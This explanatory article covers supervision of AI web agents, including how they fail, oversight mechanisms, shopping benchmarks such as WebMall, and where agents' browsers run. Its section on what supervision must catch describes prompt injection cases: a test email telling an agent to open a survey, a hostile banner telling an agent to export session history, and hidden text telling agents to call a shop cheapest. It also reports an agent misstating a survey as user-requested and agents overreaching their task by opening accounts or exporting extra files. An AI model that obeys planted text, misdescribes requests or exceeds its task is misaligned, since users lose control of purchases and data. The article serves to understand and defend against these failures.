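# Supervising AI agents that use the web for people

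## What web agents are and why people supervise them

A web agent is an AI system that operates a web browser, over many steps, to complete a task for a person, such as finding the cheapest shop for a particular pair of running shoes or moving a dentist's appointment to another week. The agent opens pages, reads them, clicks, types and in some products pays. A reader can ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but by the time someone notices a web agent's mistake, the wrong item may already have been shipped. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on AI systems that operate software, starts from the same difference, noting that a small error in live software can delete a file or transfer money unintentionally. Supervision is whatever a person, or a program acting for that person, does to keep the agent's actions in line with what the person wants.

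The agent works in a loop in which it observes the current page, chooses an action, carries it out and observes the page again, until it finishes or gives up. The sequence of observations and actions is called a trajectory. Chen and colleagues write the choice of action as a policy, $\pi(a_t \mid h_t, o_t, g, c)$, where the action $a$ at step $t$ depends on what the agent has retained so far ($h$), what it observes now ($o$), the user's goal ($g$) and the user's constraints ($c$). In the request "Find these shoes in size 42, spend no more than 120 euros, and ask me before buying", the first part is the goal and the other two are constraints.

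### Pages, sessions and instructions

An agent can read a web page as a screenshot or as text. The text version is often the accessibility tree, a structured list of the page's buttons, fields and labels that browsers build for screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people. The agent can identify a shop's buy button exactly in the tree, where it is an entry of type "button" labelled "Place order", but has to estimate the button's position in a screenshot. Structured text gives more precise control where a site provides it properly, as Chen and colleagues explain, while screenshots work almost everywhere but leave more room for misread labels and misplaced clicks. Either way, the information the agent uses may be quite different from what the user would notice on the same page.

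Websites remember visitors through cookies, small pieces of data that a site gives to the browser and the browser returns with every later request. After a person signs in, a cookie marks that browser as signed in, and this signed-in state is called a session. Whoever controls the session can act as the user without needing the password, for example by looking up saved addresses, paying with the stored card, or canceling last week's order. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newest agents can sign in to sites through a password manager, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) states that the company's assistant never directly sees passwords or sign-in tokens. Both arrangements guard against theft of the credentials, but neither by itself limits what the agent does once signed in.

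A browser tells sites apart by their origin, which is the combination of protocol, domain and port. It prevents a script on a shoe shop's page from reading a bank page open in the next tab, because the two pages have different origins. A web agent with access to both tabs can read both and copy text from one to the other, as a person can, so the browser's restriction does not stop an agent that someone has misled into doing this.

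A few lines of text may be enough to mislead a web agent. Prompt injection is text placed in a page, email or file that an agent reads and wrongly follows as an instruction. Agents are vulnerable to it because the user's wishes, harmless page content and an attacker's text can all arrive in the same stream. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the safety report for an early web agent called Operator, includes a test email with an instruction in the title to open it immediately and another in the body to take a survey. With OpenAI's protections in place, the agent stopped and asked the user before following the link. OpenAI presents this as a success, and it was one, but the agent described the survey in its question as something the user had requested, so a hurried user might well have said yes.

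A consequential action is one that is hard to undo or that commits the user, such as paying, sending a message or deleting data. An action's appearance on screen does not reliably show whether it is consequential, since one click can either bring up the next photograph of a shoe or order the shoe. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) gives a less obvious example: an agent typing personal information into an online form when the user did not expect to share it. Some shops now build the distinction into their own software. In September 2026 Shopify, which supplies the software behind many online shops, extended its WebMCP tools (functions a site offers to agents directly, so they don't have to find buttons) into the checkout. An agent can update the shopper's checkout, but it places the order only after the buyer confirms, according to *Shopify Extends WebMCP Into Checkout For Browser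 Agents* (Southern, 2026).

### What supervision has to catch

When OpenAI released Operator, it sorted the risks by who might be "misaligned", meaning at odds with the intended outcome: the user might ask for something harmful, the model might make a harmful mistake, or the website might be hostile. This division suits a company deciding what to release, which has to guard against some of its own customers, better than it suits the customers themselves. Most people shopping for shoes have no harmful purpose, though they may well give a vague instruction, and the model's mistakes include two problems that need different remedies. The customer has four things to catch.

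The simplest reason to supervise agents is that they make mistakes, such as ordering the right shoes in the wrong size. OpenAI measured how often this happened by running Operator's model, without its safeguards, on 100 prompts resembling the tasks it expected from users. It found 13 errors that caused some nuisance. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: an email to the wrong recipient, two cases of labels stripped from emails in bulk, a wrong item in a food order, and a reminder to take medication set for the wrong date. The test used a model from January 2025 and a small set of invented tasks, so we can infer very little from its error rate about agents on sale now. The range of consequences is more informative. Setting a reminder for the wrong date is the same kind of mistake whether the reminder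 is for medicine or a library book, and only someone who knows what it is for can tell how much the mistake matters.

Manipulation by a website differs from ordinary mistakes because an adversary chooses the errors. A product page might carry hidden instructions for agents to report its shop as the cheapest. OpenAI compiled 31 prompt injection scenarios from situations that had caught earlier versions of its model, and without protections the model was susceptible in 62% of them. These scenarios were chosen to be hard, so the figure doesn't estimate the risk on an average page. According to OpenAI's later system card for ChatGPT agent, a successful injection can leak data, cause actions the user never intended, or produce a wrong answer. For price comparison, the wrong answer may be the most awkward of these, since the agent never pays, sends or deletes anything and so never reaches a step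 at which it would ask permission. Websites can also manipulate agents without giving commands. Chen and colleagues point to tests built around dark patterns, which are page designs that push visitors toward a choice. A countdown clock beside a "last pair" notice, for example, could work on an agent too.

An agent can also exceed its instructions without being attacked or clicking the wrong thing. For example, an agent asked only to compare prices might open an account at one of the shops to see the members' discount. Chen and colleagues call this scope overreach and use an example to distinguish it from similar failures. A user asks an agent to download one invoice from a customer portal, where a malicious banner tells the agent to export the full session history. The agent has broad permission to upload files, and uploads don't require approval. If the agent adopts the banner's instruction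 as its plan, the attacker has replaced its objective. If the agent still intends only to fetch the invoice, but the loose permissions let an unsafe export through, the fault lies in how someone connected the agent to its tools. The failure is scope overreach if the agent exports extra files because it read the task too broadly, with no clear influence from the banner.

Long tasks make overreach more likely because the agent has to keep following an instruction such as "draft, do not send" through dozens of intermediate steps. Chen and colleagues worry less about agents that get stuck than about agents that lose track of the constraint and carry on smoothly, looking productive from the outside.

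The last kind of problem that supervision can catch is in the request itself. A user asks for the cheapest pair and the agent correctly finds it, but on seeing the result, the user would rather pay five euros more to a shop that accepts returns. Better models could reduce this problem by asking good questions early, but they cannot eliminate it, because people often find out what they want by looking at what is on offer. OpenAI's three-way division doesn't cover this case, because its user category is about harmful requests and this user has only changed their mind.

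In the notation of the policy, an error is a bad choice of $a$, and manipulation enters through $o$. Overreach means that the agent has lost $c$ or read $g$ too widely. If the user has second thoughts, $g$ or $c$ was wrong from the start. A supervisor usually sees only the outcome, such as the wrong shoes in the basket, which could have any of these causes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that unwanted helpfulness, gradual drift away from the goal and an attacker's interference can look alike, and they treat telling them apart as an unsolved problem.

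### Products from Operator to dots

OpenAI released Operator on 23 January 2025 as a research preview for a small group of users. It worked from screenshots, using a cursor and keyboard in a browser on OpenAI's computers, and did best on short, repeatable tasks. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025. It combined Operator's remote browser with deep research (a tool that writes long reports from many sources), a terminal for running code, and connections to services such as Google Drive. OpenAI acknowledged that an agent with so many tools could do more damage after a prompt injection, and it switched off ChatGPT's memory in the agent at launch to prevent attackers from extracting data from it.

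Other products put the agent in the user's own browser. OpenAI launched Atlas, a complete browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. It closed Atlas in the summer of 2026 and moved the functions to the ChatGPT app and an extension for Google's Chrome. In *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, Bonifacic (2026) interpreted this as OpenAI changing its strategy rather than leaving browsers behind. Google has its own agent in Chrome, called auto browse, and Anthropic offers an extension called Claude in Chrome. Where the browser runs matters a good deal for supervision, and a separate section below covers the difference.

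In the autumn of 2026 the large companies turned to assistants that keep working when the user is away. Meta's Muse reached first place in Apple's App Store ten days after its launch, ahead of ChatGPT, according to PYMNTS's *Meta’s Muse Tops ChatGPT as AI Agents Head for Checkout* (2026). On 29 September OpenAI's *Introducing dots* announced "always-on agents" called dots. The Japanese edition, OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), adds that each dot has its own cloud computer and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Dots therefore work partly as web agents and partly through direct connections that involve no web page. Anthropic followed on 21 October with a research preview of Claude Duet, which watches over a user's connected apps and checks with the user before acting. Access is by waitlist, starting with paying US subscribers.

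Dots gained the ability to make payments on 13 November, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for American subscribers to ChatGPT Pro. A dot can find products, compare them and go to the checkout, where the user sees the merchant, items, total and payment method, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan (International Business Times, *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). On 2 December OpenAI extended Wallet to Plus subscribers in the United States and opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide. Until then, a dot on a personal account had required Pro, which starts at $100, except in a November test with selected Plus users (Keverenge, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, 2026). The December update also added an activity view where users can monitor, stop or redirect their dots.

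OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives an example of a price comparison that nobody asked for. The dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Operator's safeguards relied on a user who had recently typed a request and was still around, and on sensitive sites such as email it paused when that person looked away. The television's owner may first learn of the task when asked to approve it, so the approval request also has to explain what the agent found and the reason for the proposed action. OpenAI also plans to give each dot an email address so that users can forward messages to it. Depending on who else can write to that address, it could become another way for strangers' text to reach the agent.

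### Before, during and after the task

Chen and colleagues argue that designers must deliberately build human oversight into an agent, and they list five mechanisms for it. A plan preview shows the user the intended steps before anything consequential happens. Step confirmation stops the agent before an action that is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Interruption, pause and takeover let the user halt the agent or operate the browser directly. Action explanation gives the agent's reason for a step. A preference for reversible actions steers the agent toward drafts, dry runs and recycle bins where the task allows. Because the paper is a survey, the list records what designers and researchers have proposed, and experiments are needed to test how well people use these mechanisms.

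Before the task, the user or the provider can limit which sites the agent may open, which accounts it may use, and how much it may spend. Chen and colleagues treat such limits as controls on deployment, separate from the five mechanisms. These limits are useful because they do not depend on the agent's judgement. If the browser is not signed in to any shop, no page can get the agent to charge a card stored with one. The plan preview also comes before the task, when a poor instruction is easiest to correct because nothing has happened yet. It offers little protection against a hostile page that the agent has not yet opened.

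While the agent is running, a person can follow its trace (the account of its steps shown in text or screenshots), answer its requests for confirmation, stop it or take over. A monitoring program, often a second AI model, can also check what the agent reads or proposes to do, and block an action or raise an alarm. Supervision takes attention and time, and Chen and colleagues would adjust the amount to the stakes. In their view, logging and a check afterwards may be enough for low-risk navigation, while high-impact actions generally need a preview, a confirmation or explicit approval. An approval can be out of date by the time the agent acts, because a page can change after the agent reads it and before it clicks. A user who approved the price on the product page may then pay a different one at the checkout.

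Afterwards, the user can compare the result with the request, undo what can still be undone and consult the audit record, a stored account of what the agent did, on whose instruction and with whose approval. How much anyone can put right depends heavily on the fifth mechanism, the preference for reversible actions. A shop will usually cancel an order that has not shipped, but nobody can retrieve a home address from a stranger who has already read it. If the agent only reported a price, the user may have no chance to notice a mistake until they open the recommended shop and see what the shoes cost.

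## How an agent compares prices across shops, step by step

Suppose a user gives an agent the addresses of four online shops and writes, "Find the cheapest new Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus and put it in my basket." A person can do this in a few minutes with four tabs open, but an agent has to make twenty or thirty small decisions, and one bad decision may put the wrong phone in the basket. The request closely follows a test in *WebMall* (Peeters, Steiner and colleagues, 2025), which was set in four simulated shops at the University of Mannheim. The paper was revised in April 2026 with newer models. The walkthrough below takes its mechanism from the paper but uses invented listings and prices.

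### A single step

A language model takes in text and images and produces text. It can't press a button in a browser, so a separate program connects it to the browser. At each step, this program sends the model the user's instruction, the current page, a history of the actions so far with the model's reasoning for them, and a list of the actions it may choose from. Some versions add a notepad that the model can write to and read at later steps. In the notation of the previous section, the instruction supplies $g$ and $c$, the page is $o_t$, and the history and notepad together make up $h_t$.

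Cut down to a few lines, the accessibility tree of the first shop's home page might look like this:

```
[23] searchbox "Search products"
[24] button "Search"
[31] link "Phones and tablets"
[58] button "Accept all cookies"
```

The numbers let the model refer to particular elements. Its reply contains some reasoning and then one action, in this case `fill("23", "Samsung Galaxy S24 Plus")`. The program passes the action to Playwright, a software library for controlling browsers, which finds element 23 and types the text into it. The program then reads the page again, builds a new tree and sends the next prompt. The model should now reply with `click("24")`, so a single search takes two steps.

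The Mannheim agents can take only a few kinds of action, such as going to an address, clicking, filling in a field and scrolling. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar list, which includes choosing from a menu and going back a page, and extends it so that agents can also transcribe audio or pull still frames from a video.

An agent that sees only screenshots may have to specify where on the screen to click. In *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026), a report from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, the agents click at pixel coordinates such as (210, 237). They can also send several actions in one batch, which saves time, but the model may then choose its third click before seeing what the first one did.

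### From the first search to the basket

The instruction leaves out the storage size, the color, and whether delivery counts toward the price. Suppose the user wants the 256 GB version at the lowest total cost, and the shops stock the following.

| Shop | What a search turns up | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Galaxy S24 Plus, 256 GB, new | €689 | free |
| B | Galaxy S24 Plus, 256 GB, "renewed" | €559 | free |
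| C | Galaxy S24+, 256 GB, new | €679 | €14.90 |
| D | Galaxy S24, 256 GB, new; the S24 Plus (€699) is on the second page of results | €599 | free |

The right answer is shop A. At each shop, the agent opens the site, types the product name, starts the search, opens the product page and reads the price, which takes four or five steps. Checking four shops, plus a few steps for the basket, takes around twenty steps in total.

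The listings at shops B and D could lead an agent into the most common kind of mistake, accepting a product that is nearly right. "Renewed" means refurbished, and the plain S24 is a smaller phone. *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML* (Steiner, Peeters and Bizer, 2025) classifies roughly 700 products that agents wrongly included in their answers. The largest group, about a quarter, broke a requirement in the request, and most of the errors were near misses, such as a kit of memory modules when the user wanted a single module of the same capacity. The agents also sometimes read "more than" or "less than" as "equal to". Those agents ran on GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from 2025, so the error rates are out of date. Near misses are still a natural mistake, though, because so much of the listing matches the request.

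An agent can also leave a whole shop out of the comparison by mistake. Shop C writes "S24+", and a crude search engine may find nothing for "S24 Plus", so the agent may conclude that the shop doesn't sell the phone. *BrowserArena*, a platform on which people set agents tasks on the open web, uses step-by-step human annotations to identify three things that agents repeatedly fail to do: solve captchas (the puzzles that sites use to keep out automated visitors), remove pop-up banners and go directly to a web address. An agent that can't get past a banner at shop A may continue with only the other three shops.

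The agent can misjudge the price in shop C even after finding the right phone. Shop C lists it at €679, the lowest price on any correct product page, but delivery brings the total to €693.90. A shop may not show the delivery charge until the checkout, so an agent that compares only product pages would miss it. The WebMall tests wouldn't catch this error because they define the cheapest offer by its listed price. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) included delivery fees and coupons in *ComboShoppingBench*, which tested whether agents kept to a budget in a simulated Chinese shopping service. The strongest agent, GPT-5.5 with reasoning on, stayed within the budget in 86% of tasks, compared with 62% with reasoning off.

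The agent can also lose information it has already read. When it moves from shop A to shop B, the tree of shop A drops out of the prompt, and the €689 remains available only if the model wrote it in its reasoning or on its notepad. If the model writes only "C: 679, cheapest so far", the delivery charge is lost for good, and the agent can choose the wrong shop even if every later step is correct.

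At some point the agent has to stop looking. *PriceBench* (2026), a study of how AI booking agents weigh price against quality and brand, cites a simulated market called Magentic Marketplace in which buying agents strongly favored the first offer they received. Speed of response gave sellers an advantage 10 to 30 times greater than quality did. An agent with that habit might settle on shop A before looking at the others, and in this example it would be right only by luck. Shop pages can also be designed to push visitors toward an early choice, which a later section covers.

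Finally, the agent returns to shop A and adds the phone to the basket. The storage menu on the product page may default to 512 GB, so the agent has to check the selection before it clicks. Steiner and colleagues found few errors in the mechanics of this stage. When a basket or checkout task failed, the agent had usually picked the wrong variant. After adding the phone, the agent reports that it has finished, but this report may be wrong.

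A user who checks the basket can spot a wrong variant or a refurbished phone. But they can't tell from the basket that the agent skipped a shop or forgot a price, because the phone is the right one from a real shop and only its price is too high. To find out, the user has to read the trace or repeat the search.

### The WebMall results

Peeters and colleagues filled their four shops with 4,421 real offers for electronics from an October 2024 web archive. The shops have different layouts and category menus, and the product titles run from 6 to 264 characters, much as they do when thousands of merchants write their own. The 91 tasks range from finding every offer for a named processor to buying a named motherboard at the lowest price. An agent has 50 steps for each task and submits its answer, usually a set of product URLs, on a separate page.

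Let $G$ be the correct set of offers and $A$ the agent's answer. Precision is the share of the agent's answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the correct offers that the agent found:

$$P = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The F1 score combines the two. The completion rate is stricter: a task counts only if $A$ and $G$ are identical.

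If the task were to find all new 256 GB S24 Plus offers in the table above, the correct set would be A, C and the phone on the second page at D. An agent that takes the top result from every shop returns four offers, two of which are correct. Its precision is 2/4 (50%), its recall is 2/3 (67%) and its F1 score is 57%, and it has not completed the task. If the task is to find the single cheapest offer, an agent that returns one wrong offer scores zero on all of these measures, whether that offer is one euro too expensive or is for a refurbished phone.

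GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, completed 63% of the cheapest-product tasks in its best configuration and 69% of the searches for a specific product. Its results depended on what the program sent it at each step.

| Input to GPT-5.4 | Cheapest product | Search and purchase | Average steps | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 54% | 5 of 8 tasks | 25 | 128 s | $0.40 |
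| Tree and notepad | 63% | 6 of 8 | 23 | 165 s | $0.56 |
| Tree and screenshot | 43% | 6 of 8 | 23 | 141 s | $0.44 |
| Screenshot only | 37% | 2 of 8 | 31 | 166 s | $0.34 |

The steps, times and costs are averages over all 91 tasks. The agent takes 23 steps in 165 seconds, or about one every seven seconds, and someone watching would have to keep up with roughly that pace.

The notepad helped GPT-5.4 compare prices, as one would expect, because the agent has to carry numbers from shop to shop. Its completion rate rose by nine points on the 26 cheapest-product tasks, but that is only two or three tasks. On specific products, the rate fell from 69% to 65%, a loss of about one task out of 23. For Qwen 3.6 Plus, the other model in the study, the notepad helped a lot with specific products but left the completion rate on the cheapest ones unchanged. Peeters and colleagues attribute this to Qwen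 visiting more pages before it found the right one, which gave it more to keep track of. There is good reason in principle to give an agent a notepad, but these results don't show how much it helps.

For these two models, adding screenshots to the tree usually made results worse, and using screenshots alone made GPT-5.4 much worse at comparing prices. Qwen with screenshots alone failed almost every task and used 49 of its 50 steps on average. In the traces, it kept clicking on an element that was invisible or no longer there.

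With the tree, GPT-5.4 completed every task that consisted only of filling a basket or checking out. It lost points when it had to find the relevant offers and choose among them.

### How small errors add up

If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and the steps are independent of one another, the chance that all 50 are right is

$$0.99^{50} \approx 0.61$$

An agent with 99% accuracy per step would fail about two in five 50-step tasks. To complete 95% of them, it would need about 99.9% accuracy per step. For WebMall, with a 63% completion rate and about 23 steps per task, the same calculation gives roughly 98% accuracy per step.

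This is a useful warning about long tasks, but the calculation assumes that every wrong step ruins the task and that an error at one step doesn't make an error at the next more or less likely. Both assumptions are false, and they bias the result in different directions.

The formula is too pessimistic because agents can recover from errors. If the agent opens the page for the wrong phone, it can read the title and go back, losing two steps. If it catches four out of five of its errors this way, only 0.2% of steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success over 50 steps rises to about 90%.

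Errors also cluster within tasks, so a given number of them spoils fewer tasks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 long tasks on the live web and graded each on about six requirements. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, met 69% of the requirements on average. It met all of them in 44.5% of tasks, compared with the roughly 10% expected if the requirements were independent. In some tasks it evidently failed many requirements, perhaps because a site blocked it or it lost track of the task early.

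Failures don't always cluster this strongly. In the shopping tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.5 passed four separate checks at rates of 84%, 84%, 92% and 90%. It passed all four in 61% of tasks, close to the 59% expected if the checks were independent. The checks covered quite different things, such as whether the products suited the request and whether the reported sums were correct, so it makes sense that failing one was only weakly related to failing the others.

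But the formula is too optimistic if steps get harder as the task goes on. By step 40, the model has a long history to read and several prices to track. If its accuracy is 99% for the first 25 steps and 97% for the next 25, the chance of a clean run falls from 61% to 36%. Some mistakes also make the next one almost certain. For example, Qwen repeatedly clicked a dead element because its input was much the same each time and it gave the same reply.

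Assuming that attempts are independent also overstates how much retries help. Under that assumption, an agent with a 61% chance of success would succeed at least once in two attempts about 84% of the time. But when Artificial Analysis had four models repeat the same office tasks, 29% to 54% of each model's lost points were on items it got wrong on every attempt. A user who is unsure about a price comparison and asks the same agent to run it again may therefore get the same wrong answer and take the agreement as confirmation.

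### Shops that answer agents directly

If the number of steps were the main problem, removing most of them should fix price comparison. Some sites now let agents skip most steps by offering a structured interface, such as Shopify's WebMCP tools, mentioned in the previous section.

Steiner and colleagues gave the four WebMall shops several such interfaces and ran the same tasks through each. With the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shop publishes functions that an agent can call, for instance to search its catalog or add an item to the cart. The functions and result formats differ from shop to shop. With NLWeb, the agent sends the shop a question in ordinary language, and the shop runs the search and returns a list in a standard vocabulary. The researchers also tried retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where the agent looks for products in an index already built from copies of the shops'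 pages instead of visiting the shops.

The MCP and NLWeb agents made four to six queries per task on average, compared with 23 steps for the agent that clicked through pages. Averaged over four models, a task took 291 seconds with page-clicking, 62 with MCP, 53 with NLWeb and 50 with RAG. For specific products the results were also better, with F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.92, compared with 0.77 for page-clicking.

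Price comparison didn't follow the pattern. With GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, the page-clicking agent completed 75% of the cheapest-product tasks, ahead of RAG at 72%, MCP at 69% and NLWeb at 65%. The group had only 26 tasks, so the page-clicking agent's lead amounts to one to three tasks, too few to conclude that clicking is better. Six calls that are each 99% accurate should all succeed 94% of the time, but every agent fell well short of that. The MCP and NLWeb agents often found the right offers but chose one that was slightly too expensive, so their more direct access to the data didn't help much.

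GPT-5's 75% is also higher than the 63% that the newer GPT-5.4 reached in the revised WebMall paper, apparently with the same agent design. The newer model seems unlikely to be worse at this. A test with 26 tasks is probably too small to separate the two models, and small differences in set-up or averaging may account for the rest of the gap.

An agent that clicks through pages leaves a long series of screens for its supervisor to review. The user can recognize these screens and compare them with the shop's own site, but the important detail may be a single word on one of them, such as "renewed". An agent that uses a structured interface leaves a short list of calls and results, with separate fields for the product, price and currency. A program can easily check this list, and Steiner and colleagues suggest running simple tests of price and attributes before the agent settles on an answer.

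The shop, however, decides what goes into the list. With NLWeb, neither the agent nor the user sees the offers that the shop's search left out, whereas a person looking at the ordinary page might notice a second page of results. With RAG, the problem is different: the index holds the price from the day someone copied the page, so an agent could report that price after the shop has raised it.

### Newer models and live websites

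The newest model in the WebMall results dates from March 2026, and models have improved a great deal since. In December 2026 Artificial Analysis published the results of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%, working only from screenshots. The company had wanted a benchmark that would separate the leading models, but gave up because it couldn't find fair tasks that were hard enough. Several models, including Terra and Opus, lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The weakness with screenshots that Peeters and colleagues observed in GPT-5.4 was evidently a weakness of that generation of models.

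The remaining problem was misreading. Across the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined in detail, values misread from the screen caused between 48% and 100% of the lost points. In a price comparison, an agent might read €689 as €639. A supervisor would find this hard to catch because nothing else in the trace looks wrong. The agent visited every shop, opened the right pages and picked the lowest number it had written down.

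Scores are lower where the tasks are more varied and the grading is stricter. In November 2026, Kerboua and colleagues tested agents on 300 tasks across 20 simulated web applications. The two best agents, running on GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each completed 62.3%. The difference from 98% is partly due to scoring. Artificial Analysis gives credit for each correct item in a file, while Kerboua and colleagues count a task as complete only if the agent meets every criterion. About a third of their tasks also require work across more than one site, which matters a good deal when buying a phone. About a quarter depend on audio or video, which a phone purchase rarely involves.

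Long tasks on a computer are still so slow that few people will sit and watch an agent finish one. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of general computer use, at roughly 40 minutes per task. The model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

Agents have scored lower on live websites, which can change and may try to block them, than on simulated ones. In the Odysseys tests, which include comparing products between retailers, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 44.5%, taking 81 steps on average, and GPT-5.4 fully completed 33.5% of tasks. *ClawBench* (2026) covers 153 everyday tasks on 144 live platforms and prevents real side effects. According to Neurohive's article *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the seven models tested, at 33.3%, and GPT-5.4 completed only 6.5%. The same two models score around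 70% on the older tests OSWorld and WebArena. Both live-web studies date from April 2026, so their scores probably understate what current agents can do. The gap between simulated and live sites is more likely to persist, though newer models may have narrowed it too.

In late August and September 2026, the press reported a less encouraging figure from a study of 45 agents by Decodo, a company that sells tools for collecting web data. No agent achieved full marks, and transactions had the lowest average score, 0.43 out of 2. TechRadar's *Research finds AI agents haven't quite mastered real-world browsing tasks* took this to mean that agents often reach the checkout but can't complete the purchase. Lagonsin (2026) gives a fuller account of the method in *AI agents fail to ace browsing tasks in Decodo test*. Decodo first scored each product on how clearly its maker documented each function,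 then tested selected claims. An agent could therefore score badly on transactions because its maker's website barely mentions them. The 0.43 is not a success rate, so it doesn't show that agents fail four purchases in five.

Six of the 45 products in the study received full marks for transactions. Comparing prices consists mostly of keeping track of information across browser tabs, and the average score for that was 0.66 out of 2. The products that received full marks for it were mainly built into the user's browser, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's Chrome extensions. Agents that ran on their own or in the cloud generally scored lower.

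## Browsers on the user's device and browsers on the provider's computers

In Decodo's study, the agents that were best at keeping track of information across tabs mostly worked inside the user's browser. With such agents, usually only the browser runs on the user's computer, while the model that chooses each click runs on the provider's servers. "Local" and "cloud" in a product description may refer to either the browser or the model.

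A local browser agent is a web agent that acts in a browser on the user's device, where the user can see it work. A remote browser agent acts in a browser on the provider's computers, and the user sees only what the provider sends back. Both terms refer to where the browser runs; in most consumer products, the model runs remotely in either case.

Comet, a browser made by the AI search company Perplexity, is local in this sense. When a user asks its assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer, sends them to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on how to navigate the site, according to a court opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026). A local browser like Comet can keep the user's cookies on the device, but the screenshots still give Perplexity the content of the pages, including any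 name or delivery address on display.

This division mattered in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorized access to computers. Amazon had won a preliminary injunction, but the Ninth Circuit court of appeals vacated it on 4 August 2026. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the court concluded the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, because the user's browser sent the requests and Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's. The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on this claim. Amazon asked for a rehearing by the full court on 18 August, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon’s Court Order Was Waiting On*.

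*Where Does an Agent's Browser Live* (2026), an essay comparing nine agent products, argues that the same reasoning would count against a provider that runs the browser on its own computers. That seems right for the network traffic. But the court also reasoned that the assistant is a tool and that only a person can "access" a computer under the statute. With a remote browser, that would not settle whether the customer or the provider is using the tool.

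### The main arrangements

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts web agents by what their browser lets them access. An extension-based agent works inside the user's existing browser, where it can access open tabs, signed-in sessions and, if the user permits it, files on the computer. A local clean-browser agent starts a separate browser on the same computer, without the user's cookies or saved passwords. It can still sign in to sites during a task and can usually still read local files.

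A remote isolated agent uses a browser in a closed-off environment on the provider's computers and has no access to the user's sessions or files. Some remote agents let the user sign in to a site, then stay signed in for later tasks. Shapira and colleagues call these agents "semi-stateful" and give OpenAI's Operator as an example.

The classification dates from June 2025, and companies have since mixed the arrangements. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, for example, the program that connects the model to the browser runs in the cloud, while the browser runs in an app on the user's desktop. According to Anthropic's *What to expect with Claude Cowork in the cloud*, Claude can keep working when the computer is closed. But the desktop app has to be open and online for Claude to use the browser in it, according to Anthropic's *Use the built-in browser in Claude Cowork*. If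 a user asks for a price comparison in that browser and then shuts the laptop, the agent may stop before it has checked every shop.

Anthropic's Chrome extension divides the work in a similar way. The agent uses the person's own Chrome, but the task belongs to the person's account, so they can start it in the browser and continue it later on another device, according to Anthropic's *The Claude in Chrome side panel is now Claude Cowork*.

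The other kind of mixture involves copying cookies. Cowork's built-in browser starts clean, then offers to import cookies from the user's ordinary browser. The user can choose site by site, but every site starts selected, with banks and email services labeled and at the top of the list. Someone who accepts the whole list has given a clean browser most of the account access that an extension would have. (The essay on nine products reports that banking and email start unselected. Anthropic's own instructions contradict this, though the company may have changed the default.)

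Browser Use, which makes software for building web agents, has a feature called Profile Sync that copies selected cookies from the user's local Chrome to a browser profile in the cloud. The cloud browser may then be able to open the accounts those cookies belong to without anyone typing a password into it. Profile Sync runs only when the customer starts it, and it doesn't keep the two browsers synchronized afterwards.

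### OpenAI's three browsers

OpenAI offers a Chrome extension, a browser built into its desktop app and a cloud browser. The same request for the cheapest phone could run in any of them.

The Chrome extension is for tasks that need the user's existing accounts. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* recommends it for sites such as Gmail, Salesforce and LinkedIn, and suggests a different browser for public pages. OpenAI wrote those instructions for Codex, its coding agent, but OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* now presents the extension as a plugin for ChatGPT.

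When someone installs the extension, Chrome asks for permissions that may include reading and changing all data on all websites and accessing browsing history from all signed-in devices. OpenAI adds its own approvals for individual sites, covered in the next section, to limit how the extension uses those permissions. If the approvals work, the user is much less exposed than the installation screen suggests, but if they fail, the extension can still do anything Chrome's permissions allow.

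The built-in browser also runs on the user's device, but with its own cookies and history. The user and ChatGPT see the same page, and the user can annotate it or sign in to a site, according to OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app*. It resembles the clean browser in the 2025 classification, but each sign-in adds an account that the agent may be able to use until the session ends or the user clears it.

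ChatGPT's cloud browser runs on a separate computer provided by OpenAI. It doesn't use the open tabs, saved passwords or existing sign-ins on the person's device, and it can continue after they close their computer or turn off their phone, according to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*. It pauses when it needs information, a sign-in or a confirmation. ChatGPT decides when to use it without the user having to select it, so some people may be using a remote browser without having thought about where it runs.

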